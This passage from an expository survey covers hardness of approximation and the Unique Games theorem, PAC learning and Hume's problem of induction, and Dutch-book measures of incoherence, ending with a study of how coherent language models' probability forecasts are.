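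Any constant gap rules out every constant approximation ratio for clique. The reduction takes a formula from the gap form and creates seven points for each clause, one for each way to satisfy it. It joins two points if they belong to different clauses and agree on any variables they share. A clique then gives a compatible way to satisfy several clauses, so the size of the largest clique is the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied together. Approximating the largest clique within a ratio above β is therefore NP-hard.

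Now suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could always find a clique at least a quarter as large as the largest, which has size ω. Form a new network whose points are ordered pairs of the original points, and join two pairs if in each position their members are joined or identical. The largest clique in the new network has ω² members, so the algorithm finds one with at least ω²/4. The first members of these pairs form a clique in the original network, as do the second members, and one of these two cliques has at least ω/2 members. This improves the ratio from 1/4 to 1/2, and repeated squaring brings it as close to 1 as we like, and so above β. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant ratio.

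### Where 7/8 comes from

Proving the exact threshold for Max-3SAT takes more work. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) recalls Håstad's theorem about equations such as x ⊕ y ⊕ z = 0. For every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which a fraction 1 − ε of the equations can hold at once from systems in which at most 1/2 + ε can. Random assignments satisfy half of the equations on average, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do appreciably better than guessing. The ε in the first case is necessary because Gaussian elimination finds a solution in polynomial time when all the equations can hold at once.

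The equation x ⊕ y ⊕ z = 0 fails for the settings 001, 010, 100 and 111. One can replace it with four clauses, each ruling out one of these settings. All four clauses hold if the equation does, and exactly three hold if it does not. If at most 1/2 + ε of the equations can hold, at most 7/8 + ε/4 of the clauses can. If 1 − ε of the equations can hold, at least 1 − ε/4 of the clauses can. This gives the 7/8 threshold for almost satisfiable formulas. Håstad used a separate argument for fully satisfiable ones.

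His theorem about equations depends on a test that adds noise to the linearity test. The written proof encodes a choice of value i by a table f that lists the i-th bit of every possible string, so in the language of voting f is a dictatorship. In a simplified version of the test, the verifier reads f(x), f(y) and f(x ⊕ y ⊕ noise), where the noise flips each bit with probability ε, and checks that the three results XOR to 0. A dictatorship passes with probability 1 − ε. The XOR of k bits passes with probability

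½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ᵏ.

For ε = 0.01 and k = 100, this is only 57%. The proof format excludes constant tables, so a table that passes noticeably more than half the time must be correlated with the XOR of a few bits. Those bits give candidates for the value the table encodes.

### The Unique Games theorem

This method did not give the exact thresholds for some simpler problems with two variables per constraint. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a stronger starting point, the Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, each constraint involves two variables, and for every value of either variable it allows exactly one value of the other. For example, the values might be the hours on a 12-hour clock, with constraints such as "b is three hours later than a".

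If all the constraints can hold, a solution is easy to find. An algorithm can guess the hour for one variable, follow the constraints from there to every connected variable, and try another hour if it reaches a contradiction, which takes at most twelve guesses. But if even 1% of the constraints must fail, following them soon produces contradictions, with no indication of which constraint to drop. Khot conjectured that for every ε and δ above zero, there is a number of possible values for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can hold from games where at most a fraction δ can.

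On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof found by an unreleased model, along with a computer-checked version. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked towards a proof. She wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and she found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) outlines the argument, which converts a 3SAT formula into a unique game whose values are bit strings of a fixed length. Each constraint requires one variable's string to equal another's XORed with a given string. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which half the constraints can hold from games in which almost none can. To raise this fraction from one half to nearly 1, the proof uses a code on which noise rarely changes the value that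 a correct encoding represents. The noise disrupts incorrect encodings except those with a simple structure, which an existing theorem handles. The computer-checked version also proves the PCP theorem and Håstad's theorem about equations from scratch.

### Vertex cover and Max-Cut

The vertex cover problem asks for the smallest set of points in a network that includes at least one end of every link. A simple algorithm repeatedly picks a link that its set does not yet cover and adds both ends. The links it picks share no ends, so any cover needs at least one point for each of them. The algorithm uses two, so its cover is at most twice as large as the smallest one, a ratio of 2. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the released papers on computer science and related fields, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed ratio below 2.

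Max-Cut is the problem of dividing a network's points into two sides so that as many links as possible have their ends on different sides. The ring with two teams is an example. Michel Goemans and David Williamson's 1995 algorithm first gives each point a direction in space instead of a side. If the directions at a link's ends are at an angle θ, the link's score is (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 0 if the directions are the same and 1 if they are opposite. Semidefinite programming can efficiently find directions whose total score is as close to the maximum as one likes. A random plane through the centre then divides the directions into two sides, separating the ends of a link with probability θ/180°.

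In the ring of five, the best arrangement places neighbours 144° apart and scores 0.905 per link, although no division can separate more than 0.8 of the links. A random plane separates each pair of neighbours with probability 144/180 = 0.8, so the algorithm does as well as possible on this ring. For other angles it can fall short of the best division, but the probability of separation is never less than 0.878 times the score, with the lowest ratio at about 134°. It is now NP-hard to guarantee any fixed ratio above this minimum ratio.

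| Problem | Ratio achievable in polynomial time | NP-hard to guarantee | Limit proved before October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 1 − ε for every ε > 0 | Exactly 1 | The same |
| Max-3SAT | 7/8 | Above 7/8 | The same |
| Max-Cut | 0.878 | Above 0.878 | Above 16/17, about 0.941 |
| Vertex cover | 2 | Below 2 | Below √2, about 1.414 |
| Clique | Slightly better than 1/n | 1/n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0 | The same |

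### Raghavendra's theorem

In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra proved that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, algorithms based on semidefinite programming are optimal for Max-Cut, Max-3SAT and every similar problem (summarised in Chae, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Min-CSPs on Complete Instances III*). In these problems the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible, and the constraints may be of any fixed kinds, provided that each involves a bounded number of variables with a fixed finite set of values. Since the conjecture is now a theorem, improving on the approximation ratio of these algorithms by any fixed amount is NP-hard. Moshkovitz reports that OpenAI's release also contains direct proofs for Max-Cut and for the general case that do not use unique games.

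Raghavendra's proof turns any example where semidefinite programming overestimates the true optimum into a hardness result. The ring of five has a semidefinite score of 0.905 and a true optimum of 0.8, so it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which some division separates 90.4% of the links from networks in which none separates more than 80.1%. The best algorithm and the best hardness proof therefore both depend on the gap between the semidefinite score and the true optimum.

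### Perfect solutions and counting failures

The Unique Games theorem does not settle problems in which a perfect solution is known to exist, because unique games are easy in that case. An important example is graph colouring when three colours are known to be enough to give linked points different colours, but the colouring itself is not given. The best polynomial-time algorithm for n points uses slightly fewer than n^0.2 colours, or roughly 16 for a million points, ignoring constant factors. Fei and colleagues proved that finding a colouring with k colours is NP-hard for every fixed number k, which was previously known only up to k = 5. They used constraints that allow four values of one variable for each value of the other. For these constraints, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which all the constraints can hold from games in which almost none can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed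 In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Fei and colleagues hurried to publish after hearing rumours in September that OpenAI had proved Khot's conjecture.

The achievable ratio also depends on whether one counts satisfied or violated constraints. If 99.9% of the constraints can hold, a solution that satisfies 99% of them has a ratio of 0.991 by satisfied constraints, but it violates ten times as many as necessary. If all the constraints can hold, any finite ratio by violated constraints requires a perfect solution. For clauses with two variables, setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies three quarters of the clauses on average. But Chae and colleagues note that the best known algorithm for minimising violated clauses has a ratio that grows like √(log n), and that the conjecture implies that every constant ratio is NP-hard to achieve.

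More constraints can make approximation easier. If a constant fraction of all groups of k variables have a constraint, polynomial-time algorithms can bring the share of satisfied constraints as close to the optimum as one likes. But minimising the number of unsatisfied constraints can remain hard even if every group has one. When every group of three variables has exactly one clause, Chae and colleagues can approximate the minimum number of unsatisfied clauses to within a power of log n. They also prove that approximating it to within any constant factor is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, and they point out that OpenAI's proof removes this condition.

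### What still depends on P ≠ NP

NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP. Fortnow, who believes that P ≠ NP, wrote in December 2026 that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. If P equalled NP, every threshold in the table would disappear, because polynomial-time algorithms could find exact optima. Fortnow points out that those algorithms might still be too slow to use.

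Even if P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem need not take exponential time. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* that the disproof does not establish that P equals NP. For unique games, an algorithm by Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer already took less than exponential time. That algorithm is compatible with the Unique Games theorem because the theorem's proof produces games enormously larger than the formulas they come from. According to Xie, both the number of possible values and the exponent of the polynomial grow like a tower of exponents as the noise level shrinks. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how hard a unique game of ordinary size is.

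All these results also concern the worst case, and restricting the inputs can change the threshold. Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026) gives an example from a new textbook on hardness. For networks where each point has at most three links, an efficient algorithm that approximates vertex cover within any fixed ratio below 145/144 would imply P = NP, whereas the threshold for general networks is 2.

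The theorems don't establish how common the hard inputs are, which depends on the distribution of inputs, as it does for halting. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow observes that current software can often solve or closely approximate practical cases of NP-hard problems such as satisfiability and finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. He now treats a proof of NP-hardness as a reason to try other approaches, whereas computer scientists once took it as a reason to give up.

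## Learning from examples with a small chance of a small error

An approximation algorithm for an NP-hard problem is given the whole problem and lacks only the time to solve it exactly. A learner sees some cases and must predict others, so it lacks the information to guarantee correct predictions, however much time it has. This impossibility was known long before computer science and does not depend on whether P equals NP.

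In 1739, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that no method can guarantee a general rule from a finite set of observations. People who have always found bread nourishing expect the next loaf to nourish them too, but any finite record of nourishing loaves is consistent with the next one being poisonous. Hume also asked whether anything short of a guarantee could support the expectation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument, the expectation assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot establish this, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from nature's past uniformity to its future uniformity relies on the same assumption.

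### Probably approximately correct

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced a weaker goal, now known as "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning. A learner receives examples, each a case with its correct label, such as a mushroom marked edible or poisonous. The cases are drawn independently from one probability distribution, which the learner does not know. The learner also has a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate rules. H is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, some number of examples m is enough for the learner to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that mislabels a new case from the same distribution with probability at most ε. The same m must work for every distribution and whichever rule in H is correct.

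The tolerance ε allows the learner to be wrong about a small share of future cases. The tolerance δ allows a small chance that the learner exceeds even that error, because the examples may be unrepresentative. In general both are necessary. If two rules disagree only about a type of mushroom that accounts for one in a billion mushrooms, a sample of fixed size will almost certainly not include it, so the learner cannot count on finding the exact rule. And however large the sample, there is some chance that every mushroom in it is of the same type.

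Suppose a forager records 20 yes-or-no properties of each mushroom, and the edible mushrooms are exactly those that have every property on some unknown list. There are 2²⁰ possible lists, about a million. The forager can start with all 20 properties and cross off any that an edible example lacks. The remaining list fits every example.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, show how many examples are enough for any finite class that contains the correct rule. Call a rule bad if its error is above ε. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

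m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

In that case, any rule that fits all the examples probably has an error of at most ε. For the forager, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 20 × (13.86 + 4.61), which rounds up to 370 examples.

| Rules in the class | ε | δ | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ | 0.05 | 0.01 | 370 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 554 |
| 2⁴⁰ | 0.05 | 0.01 | 647 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.005 | 0.01 | 3,694 |

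The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the class and with the inverse of the allowed chance of failure. Reducing the allowed error to a tenth takes ten times as many examples.

If no rule in the class is correct, the learner can still aim for an error within ε of the best rule's, though even the best rule may have a large error. The corresponding bound has ε² in the denominator, and the forager would need about 15,300 examples.

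Valiant also required the learner to finish in a polynomial number of steps. The forager's method easily does, but Valiant expected computational complexity to seriously limit what machines could learn.

### No free lunch

The forager's 370 examples are enough only because the class excludes nearly all the ways to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous. There are 2²⁰ types of mushroom, so there are 2 to the power 2²⁰ ways to sort them. If the class included every one of these ways, the bound would be 14.5 million examples, far more than the number of types.

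A no-free-lunch theorem shows that no cleverer method avoids the problem. Suppose a learner sees m examples from a domain of at least 2m points. Then there are a distribution and a correct rule for which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, gives a short proof, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose 2m points, make them equally likely, and label each by tossing a coin.
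2. The examples cover at most m of the points, so a new case is one the learner has not seen with probability at least 1/2. The learner's guess about an unseen label is right half the time. Its error, averaged over all labellings and samples, is therefore at least 1/4.
3. Some particular labelling must then give an average error of at least 1/4. Take that as the correct rule.
4. Let q be the probability that the error is 1/8 or more. The average error is at most q + (1 − q)/8, which reaches 1/4 only if q is at least 1/7.

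Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has written a version of this proof that a computer can check.

If every way of sorting the mushrooms is allowed, even half a million examples do not guarantee an error below 1/8. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's more general version implies that for every learner given 370 examples, some way of sorting the mushrooms leaves its average error at 49.98% or more, practically the same as guessing. On an infinite domain, the class of all rules is not PAC learnable, because no finite sample covers half of the points.

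A learner that ignores the data and always outputs the unlucky rule makes no errors when that rule is the correct one. So the theorem shows that every learner fails on some task at which another learner succeeds.

### VC dimension

The number of rules in a class does not determine whether it is learnable. Suppose a drug is safe at every dose up to some unknown cutoff. There are infinitely many possible cutoffs, but a learner can use the highest dose it has seen to be safe as its estimate. Its error exceeds 5% only if no example falls in the range just below the true cutoff that holds 5% of the distribution. With 90 examples, the chance of that is 0.95⁹⁰, or less than 1%.

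The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found the right measure around 1970. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can label those points in every possible way. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. The cutoff rules have VC dimension 1, because they shatter any single dose but no pair of doses, since no cutoff makes the higher dose safe and the lower one unsafe. The forager's class has VC dimension 20. It shatters the 20 mushrooms that each lack exactly one property, because a list excludes exactly those whose missing property it includes. Shattering 21 points would take 2²¹ rules, more than the class contains.

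A class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is d, the number of examples needed is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. The no-free-lunch proof shows why an infinite dimension rules out learning. For every m, the class shatters some set of 2m points, which means that every labelling of those points comes from a rule in the class. This includes the labelling that defeats a learner working from m examples when all the probability is on those points.

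A class of curves can be too rich to learn from examples even if a short formula defines it. Strevens (2009) discusses an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*. The curves y = a sin bx have only two adjustable numbers, a and b, but their VC dimension is infinite because a curve that oscillates fast enough can pass close to almost any set of points.

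A learner can handle some classes of infinite VC dimension if the sample size need not be fixed in advance. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of “Reliable Reasoning”*, describe Vapnik's method of structural risk minimization, which arranges the rules in a series of classes of increasing VC dimension and balances a rule's fit to the data against its place in the series. With a suitable series, the expected error approaches the lowest that any rule could achieve as the number of examples grows, whatever the distribution. But there is no general bound on how many examples this takes. As with the procedure that eventually gives the right answer about halting, the user cannot be sure at any point that the result is close to the best possible.

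### Learning problems that set theory cannot settle

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017, revised 2019) proved in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* that not every kind of learning has a measure like VC dimension. ZFC is the set of axioms mathematicians usually base their proofs on, and a statement is independent of ZFC if it can be neither proved nor refuted from them.

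In this problem, an unknown distribution puts all its probability on a finite or countable set of points between 0 and 1. The learner sees a sample and must name a finite set of points that contains nearly all the probability. Such a set always exists. The question is whether some fixed number of examples is enough to find one, whatever the distribution.

If the points were whole numbers, the learner could simply name every number up to the largest in its sample. The next draw exceeds all m earlier ones with probability at most 1/(m + 1), so on average the learner misses at most that share of the probability. The method works because every whole number has only finitely many predecessors.

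For points between 0 and 1, the answer depends on how many real numbers there are. The smallest infinite size is ℵ₀, the size of the set of whole numbers, and the next sizes are ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. The set of real numbers is larger than ℵ₀, and the continuum hypothesis is that its size is ℵ₁. If the hypothesis is true, one can order the points so that each has only countably many predecessors, and number those predecessors 1, 2, 3 and so on. One can then summarize any finite set S by at most two of its points, which are its last member x in this ordering and the other member with the highest number among the predecessors of x. From these points one can reconstruct a finite set that contains S, made up of x and all its predecessors up to that number. Ben-David and colleagues show how to turn such summaries into a learner that, from m examples, misses at most 2/(m + 1) of the probability on average,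 or 1% with 199 examples.

If the set of real numbers has size ℵ₂, the summary needs three points, and so on. If the set is larger than ℵₙ for every whole number n, no fixed number of points is enough, and the problem is not learnable. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen's work on the continuum hypothesis led to proofs that ZFC, if consistent, is compatible with either case. With VC dimension, finitely many points and rules are always enough to show that its value is at least d. It follows that no measure with this property can determine learnability here.

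Taylor (2019) stresses in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* that this differs from the undecidability of the halting problem. The halting theorem shows that no algorithm can solve the problem, whereas here the axioms do not settle whether any suitable function from samples to answers exists, computable or not.

Learnability can be independent of ZFC even when the VC dimension is finite. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) study learners that see only positive examples and must output a rule from the class. Their class has VC dimension two and is built from a very large set A and a list of extra points b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. Each rule accepts either a single point or all of A plus one extra point.

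Suppose the learner has seen several points of A. A rule that accepts one point would miss most of the positive cases, so the learner must choose a rule that accepts all of A and one extra point, which may be a common negative case. A learner that can toss coins picks one of 100 extra points at random, so its expected error from this choice is at most 1%. A deterministic learner can vary its choice only with the sample. If A is large enough, a theorem by Paul Erdős and Richard Rado gives an infinite subset of A on which the learner nearly always chooses the same extra point, and one can then make that point a common negative case. For some choices of A, whether A is large enough depends on which axioms one adds to ZFC.

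These results require infinite domains. A computer that stores numbers in 64 bits can represent at most 2⁶⁴ points between 0 and 1, and a learner could list them all. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues accept that their problem may not arise in practice. They take their result as a sign that the general definition of learnability is fragile, since whether a problem is learnable can depend on the choice of set theory.

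### Learning theory and Hume's problem

Harman and Kulkarni argued in *Reliable Reasoning* (2007) that PAC-style results bear on the problem of induction. They take justifying an inductive method to mean assessing its reliability, the statistical likelihood that its conclusions are correct. Learning theorists can prove, without any observations, that certain methods are reliable whatever the distribution. In their *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson* (2009), Harman and Kulkarni describe the traditional problem as the question of what one can show a priori about induction, and deny that they meant to offer a complete theory of induction.

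One can show only a conditional claim a priori. If the examples and the future cases are independent draws from one distribution, and if the class contains a good rule, then a large enough sample will probably lead to one. Critics reply that Hume's question was about conditions of this kind. Strevens points out that anyone who assumes a stable regularity connecting the observed features with the predicted one already assumes a kind of uniformity in nature.

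The assumption of a fixed distribution also fails in ordinary cases. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in a review of *Reliable Reasoning*, give the example of predicting lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. A rule learned from past data may work well until the government introduces a laundry policy that gets the clothes cleaned but leaves the cancer rate unchanged. The statistician Glenn Shafer raised a similar objection. Harman and Kulkarni reply that the assumption is reasonable for tasks such as reading handwritten postcodes, and that the theory works well enough if conditions change slowly. This is a good defence of the theory's usefulness, but it does not answer Hume, because only induction could tell us that conditions will go on changing slowly.

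Strevens also objects that such guarantees justify methods, not the beliefs they produce. A passenger about to board an aircraft wants to know whether the theory behind its design is true, or at least predicts correctly, but learns only that it came from a method that will eventually do well. A PAC bound is somewhat better, since it applies to a stated number of examples. But its 99% is the share of samples that lead to a good rule, not the probability that the rule from this particular sample is good. That probability would depend on how plausible the candidate rules were to begin with.

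In the 1990s David Wolpert concluded from his versions of the no-free-lunch theorems that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate his reasoning in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) with somebody who predicts each morning whether his oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Every method of prediction is right every day in one history, wrong every day in one, wrong once in three histories, and wrong twice in the other three. If the histories are equally likely, every method has an expected error of one half. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) contrasts this result with the philosopher Roger White's argument that induction is reliable because it succeeds on far more sequences of events than it fails on.

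Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that treating all histories as equally likely assumes that learning is impossible, since the chance that the next breakfast is tasty is then one half, however many tasty breakfasts came before. Wolpert put the burden of proof on anyone who prefers another distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has to justify his own, and that it is unclear what a probability distribution over possible worlds would mean. Without such a distribution, we are left with only the weaker statement that no single learner succeeds in every situation where some learner does.

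They also argue that this statement concerns only algorithms that turn data alone into conclusions. Many standard methods also require the user to supply a model, such as a hypothesis class. We can only require such a method to do well relative to its model, and learning theory does distinguish good methods from bad by that standard. With the forager's 2²⁰ rules and 10,000 examples, choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the examples gives an expected error within 2.7 percentage points of the best rule in the class, while choosing the rule with the most errors gives an expected error within 2.7 points of the worst.

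This fits a view of induction that Sterkenburg and Grünwald take from the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha. Hume held that all inductive inferences rest on one assumption, the uniformity of nature. Sober replied that each inference needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. A forager who relies on a list of properties need not believe anything about nature as a whole. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this does not defeat the sceptic. The forager's assumption needs support too, presumably from inferences from earlier experience, which relied on further assumptions. In their view, the question of whether a learning algorithm's conclusions are justified reduces to Hume's original problem, and the no-free-lunch theorems do not deepen it.

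The philosopher Gerhard Schurz weakens the goal in another way. His "meta-induction" gives more weight to whichever available prediction methods have done best so far, and aims only to do nearly as well in the long run as the best of them. This requires no fixed distribution, but it is of little use if all the available methods are bad. Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that such "free lunches" exist, which come from correlations between the errors of different algorithms, but does not accept that they solve Hume's problem.

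The model-relative answer is harder to apply to modern neural networks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that in deep learning it is difficult to separate the method from the model, so there is no clearly stated assumption to defend. Such networks can also fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) examines. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes that machine learning's practical success has shown how much predictive power inductive procedures can have, but has not removed the philosophical problem. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) agrees that the probability calculus does not answer Hume, and proposes treating induction as a question of whether a person's beliefs are consistent with one another.

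## Measuring how incoherent a set of beliefs is

We can check whether a person's beliefs are consistent without settling Hume's problem. Suppose somebody has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. These add up to 1.1, but the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Credences are coherent if some probability distribution over the possible cases gives every sentence the credence the person has in it. Limited reasoners cannot be fully coherent, so philosophers and statisticians have looked for ways to measure incoherence and for reasons to think that being less incoherent is better.

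### The Dutch book theorem

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence with betting. Suppose a person with credence p in a sentence will buy or sell, for $p, a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain will then pay $0.60 for a bet on rain and $0.50 for a bet on no rain. Exactly one bet pays out, so he gets back $1 and loses $0.10 whatever the weather. A set of bets like this, each acceptable given the person's credences but together certain to lose money, is called a Dutch book.

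In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane state both directions of de Finetti's theorem, that incoherent credences always allow a Dutch book and that coherent credences never do. The second direction is easy to prove. If the credences come from a probability distribution, every bet priced at those credences has an expected value of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of such bets. The combination therefore cannot lose money in every case.

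For the other half, we treat a list of credences as a point in space. Each possible case is also a point, with a 1 for every true sentence and a 0 for every false one. The coherent credences are the weighted averages of these points, which for rain and no rain form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). An incoherent list lies outside this region, so a flat boundary separates it from the coherent credences, and the coefficients in the boundary's equation are the stakes of a Dutch book. In the example, the line x + y = 1.05 separates (0.6, 0.5) from every coherent pair, and its coefficients are both 1, which gives a stake of $1 on each bet.

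### Why full coherence is out of reach

Coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth and equal credences in logically equivalent sentences, however complicated they are. If coherence also covers mathematics, a coherent person's credence that the trillionth digit of π is 7 must be 0 or 1. But a credence of 0.1 is more sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the digit. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) credit the statistician Leonard Savage with posing the challenge of representing uncertainty that one can reduce just by thinking or computing. They propose measures of incoherence as a guide to doing this.

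Deciding whether a finite list of credences in logical sentences is coherent is an NP-complete problem. Roughly estimating how incoherent the list is can be just as hard. Suppose the list consists of a credence of 1 in one long formula. If some setting of the variables makes the formula true, this credence is coherent. If none does, the only coherent credence is 0, so the error is as large as possible. Distinguishing perfect coherence from the largest possible error is therefore NP-hard.

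### From sure loss to a degree of incoherence

The $0.10 loss depends on the size of the bets, and would be $100 if the bets were $1,000. To measure the incoherence of the credences alone, we have to divide the loss by some measure of how much is at stake. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane treat each bet as an investment by both sides, and divide the sure loss by what either the incoherent person or the gambler betting against him puts up. In later work they also divided by the total stakes or by the largest stake.

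| Divide the sure loss of $0.10 by | Amount | Degree of incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the stakes | $2.00 | 0.05 |
| Largest stake | $1.00 | 0.10 |
| What the incoherent person puts up | $1.10 | 0.091 |
| What the gambler puts up | $0.90 | 0.111 |

Each measure uses whatever bets make the ratio largest, and here those are equal bets on both sentences. Sometimes the gambler does better by ignoring a credence. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur and somebody gives them credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. A gambler who sells him $1 bets on all three puts up $1.50 and gains $0.50, a ratio of one third. A gambler who sells him only the first two bets puts up $0.70 and gains at least $0.30, a ratio of at least three sevenths.

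### Distance to the nearest coherent credences

Another measure of incoherence is how far the credences must move to become coherent. By straight-line distance, the coherent pair nearest to (0.6, 0.5) is (0.55, 0.45), so each credence moves by 0.05, for a total of 0.10. These numbers match two of the betting measures.

For a set of credences, let ε be the smallest number such that some coherent set is within ε of it on every sentence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, prove that $ε is the largest profit a gambler can guarantee from bets with total stakes of $1. According to the coherent set, a $1 bet at the person's price has an expected profit of at most $ε for the gambler. The same limit applies to any combination of bets with total stakes of $1, so none can guarantee a larger profit. The minimax theorem from game theory shows that the gambler can guarantee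 $ε. If each stake is limited to $1 instead, the same argument shows that the largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest total change in credence that would make the set coherent.

The Dutch book theorem therefore has a stability version with the best possible rate, because the largest sure loss per dollar staked equals the distance from coherence. If every credence is within 0.01 of a coherent set, nobody can guarantee a profit of more than one cent per dollar staked.

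Distance from coherence is also related to accuracy. The Brier score of a set of credences is the sum of their squared distances from the truth, counting 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain score 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it does not. The nearest coherent credences, 0.55 and 0.45, score 0.405 and 0.605. Both scores are better by 0.005, which is the squared distance between the two pairs. No alternative can guarantee a larger improvement, because somebody with credences of 0.55 and 0.45 expects them to score better than any others, and expects them to beat the original pair by only 0.005.

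De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, study such pairs of measures. The score must be strictly proper, meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score best. Each strictly proper score has a matching divergence, a kind of distance, and incoherence is the divergence to the nearest coherent credences. Moving to the nearest coherent credences, as measured by such a divergence, always increases accuracy, as *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains.

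Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory, which corresponds to the logarithmic scoring rule. Its value depends on the direction of measurement. The nearest coherent credence in rain is exactly 0.55 in one direction and 0.5505 in the other, though the incoherence is about 0.010 in both. The divergence gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.45 and 0.45 in a sentence and its negation allow the same sure loss on $1 bets as credences of 0.01 and 0.89, but the divergence rates the second pair as more than five times as incoherent.

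Hess and Levine also use the method to merge the opinions of experts. If one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.8, one can treat the two numbers as a single person's incoherent credences. Measured in one direction, the nearest coherent credence is the ordinary average, 0.70. Measured in the other, it is about 0.71, which comes from averaging the logarithms of the odds. They demonstrate the merging only on worked examples. They also propose applying the measure to language models but don't test any.

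### When the measures disagree

Suppose Ann has credence 0.6 in a sentence and 0.5 in its negation, and makes the same mistake about two other, unrelated sentences. Ben has credence 0.6 in both the first sentence and its negation, but his credences about the other two are coherent.

| Measure | Ann | Ben | More incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss divided by total stakes | 0.05 | 0.10 | Ben |
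| Sure loss divided by largest stake | 0.30 | 0.20 | Ann |
| Squared distance to coherence | 0.015 | 0.020 | Ben |

When we divide by total stakes, only the worst conflict counts, so Ann would score 0.05 even if she made the same mistake about a thousand sentences. The philosopher Julia Staffel objects that this measure therefore cannot show how incoherent a person is overall. Squared distance adds up separate mistakes, but it counts one large mistake more heavily than several small ones. If Ann had made her mistake about five sentences instead of three, her squared distance would be 0.025 and she would rank as more incoherent by that measure too.

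### How incoherent are language models?

Andrews and Sarkar used sure profit per dollar of total stakes to compare the forecasts of 15 language models. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in certain ranges. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 create four basic ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The models answered each question in a separate session. With only four basic ranges, the best Dutch book was easy to compute exactly.

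In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.0334. A gambler who buys the first two bets and sells the third is therefore sure to make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

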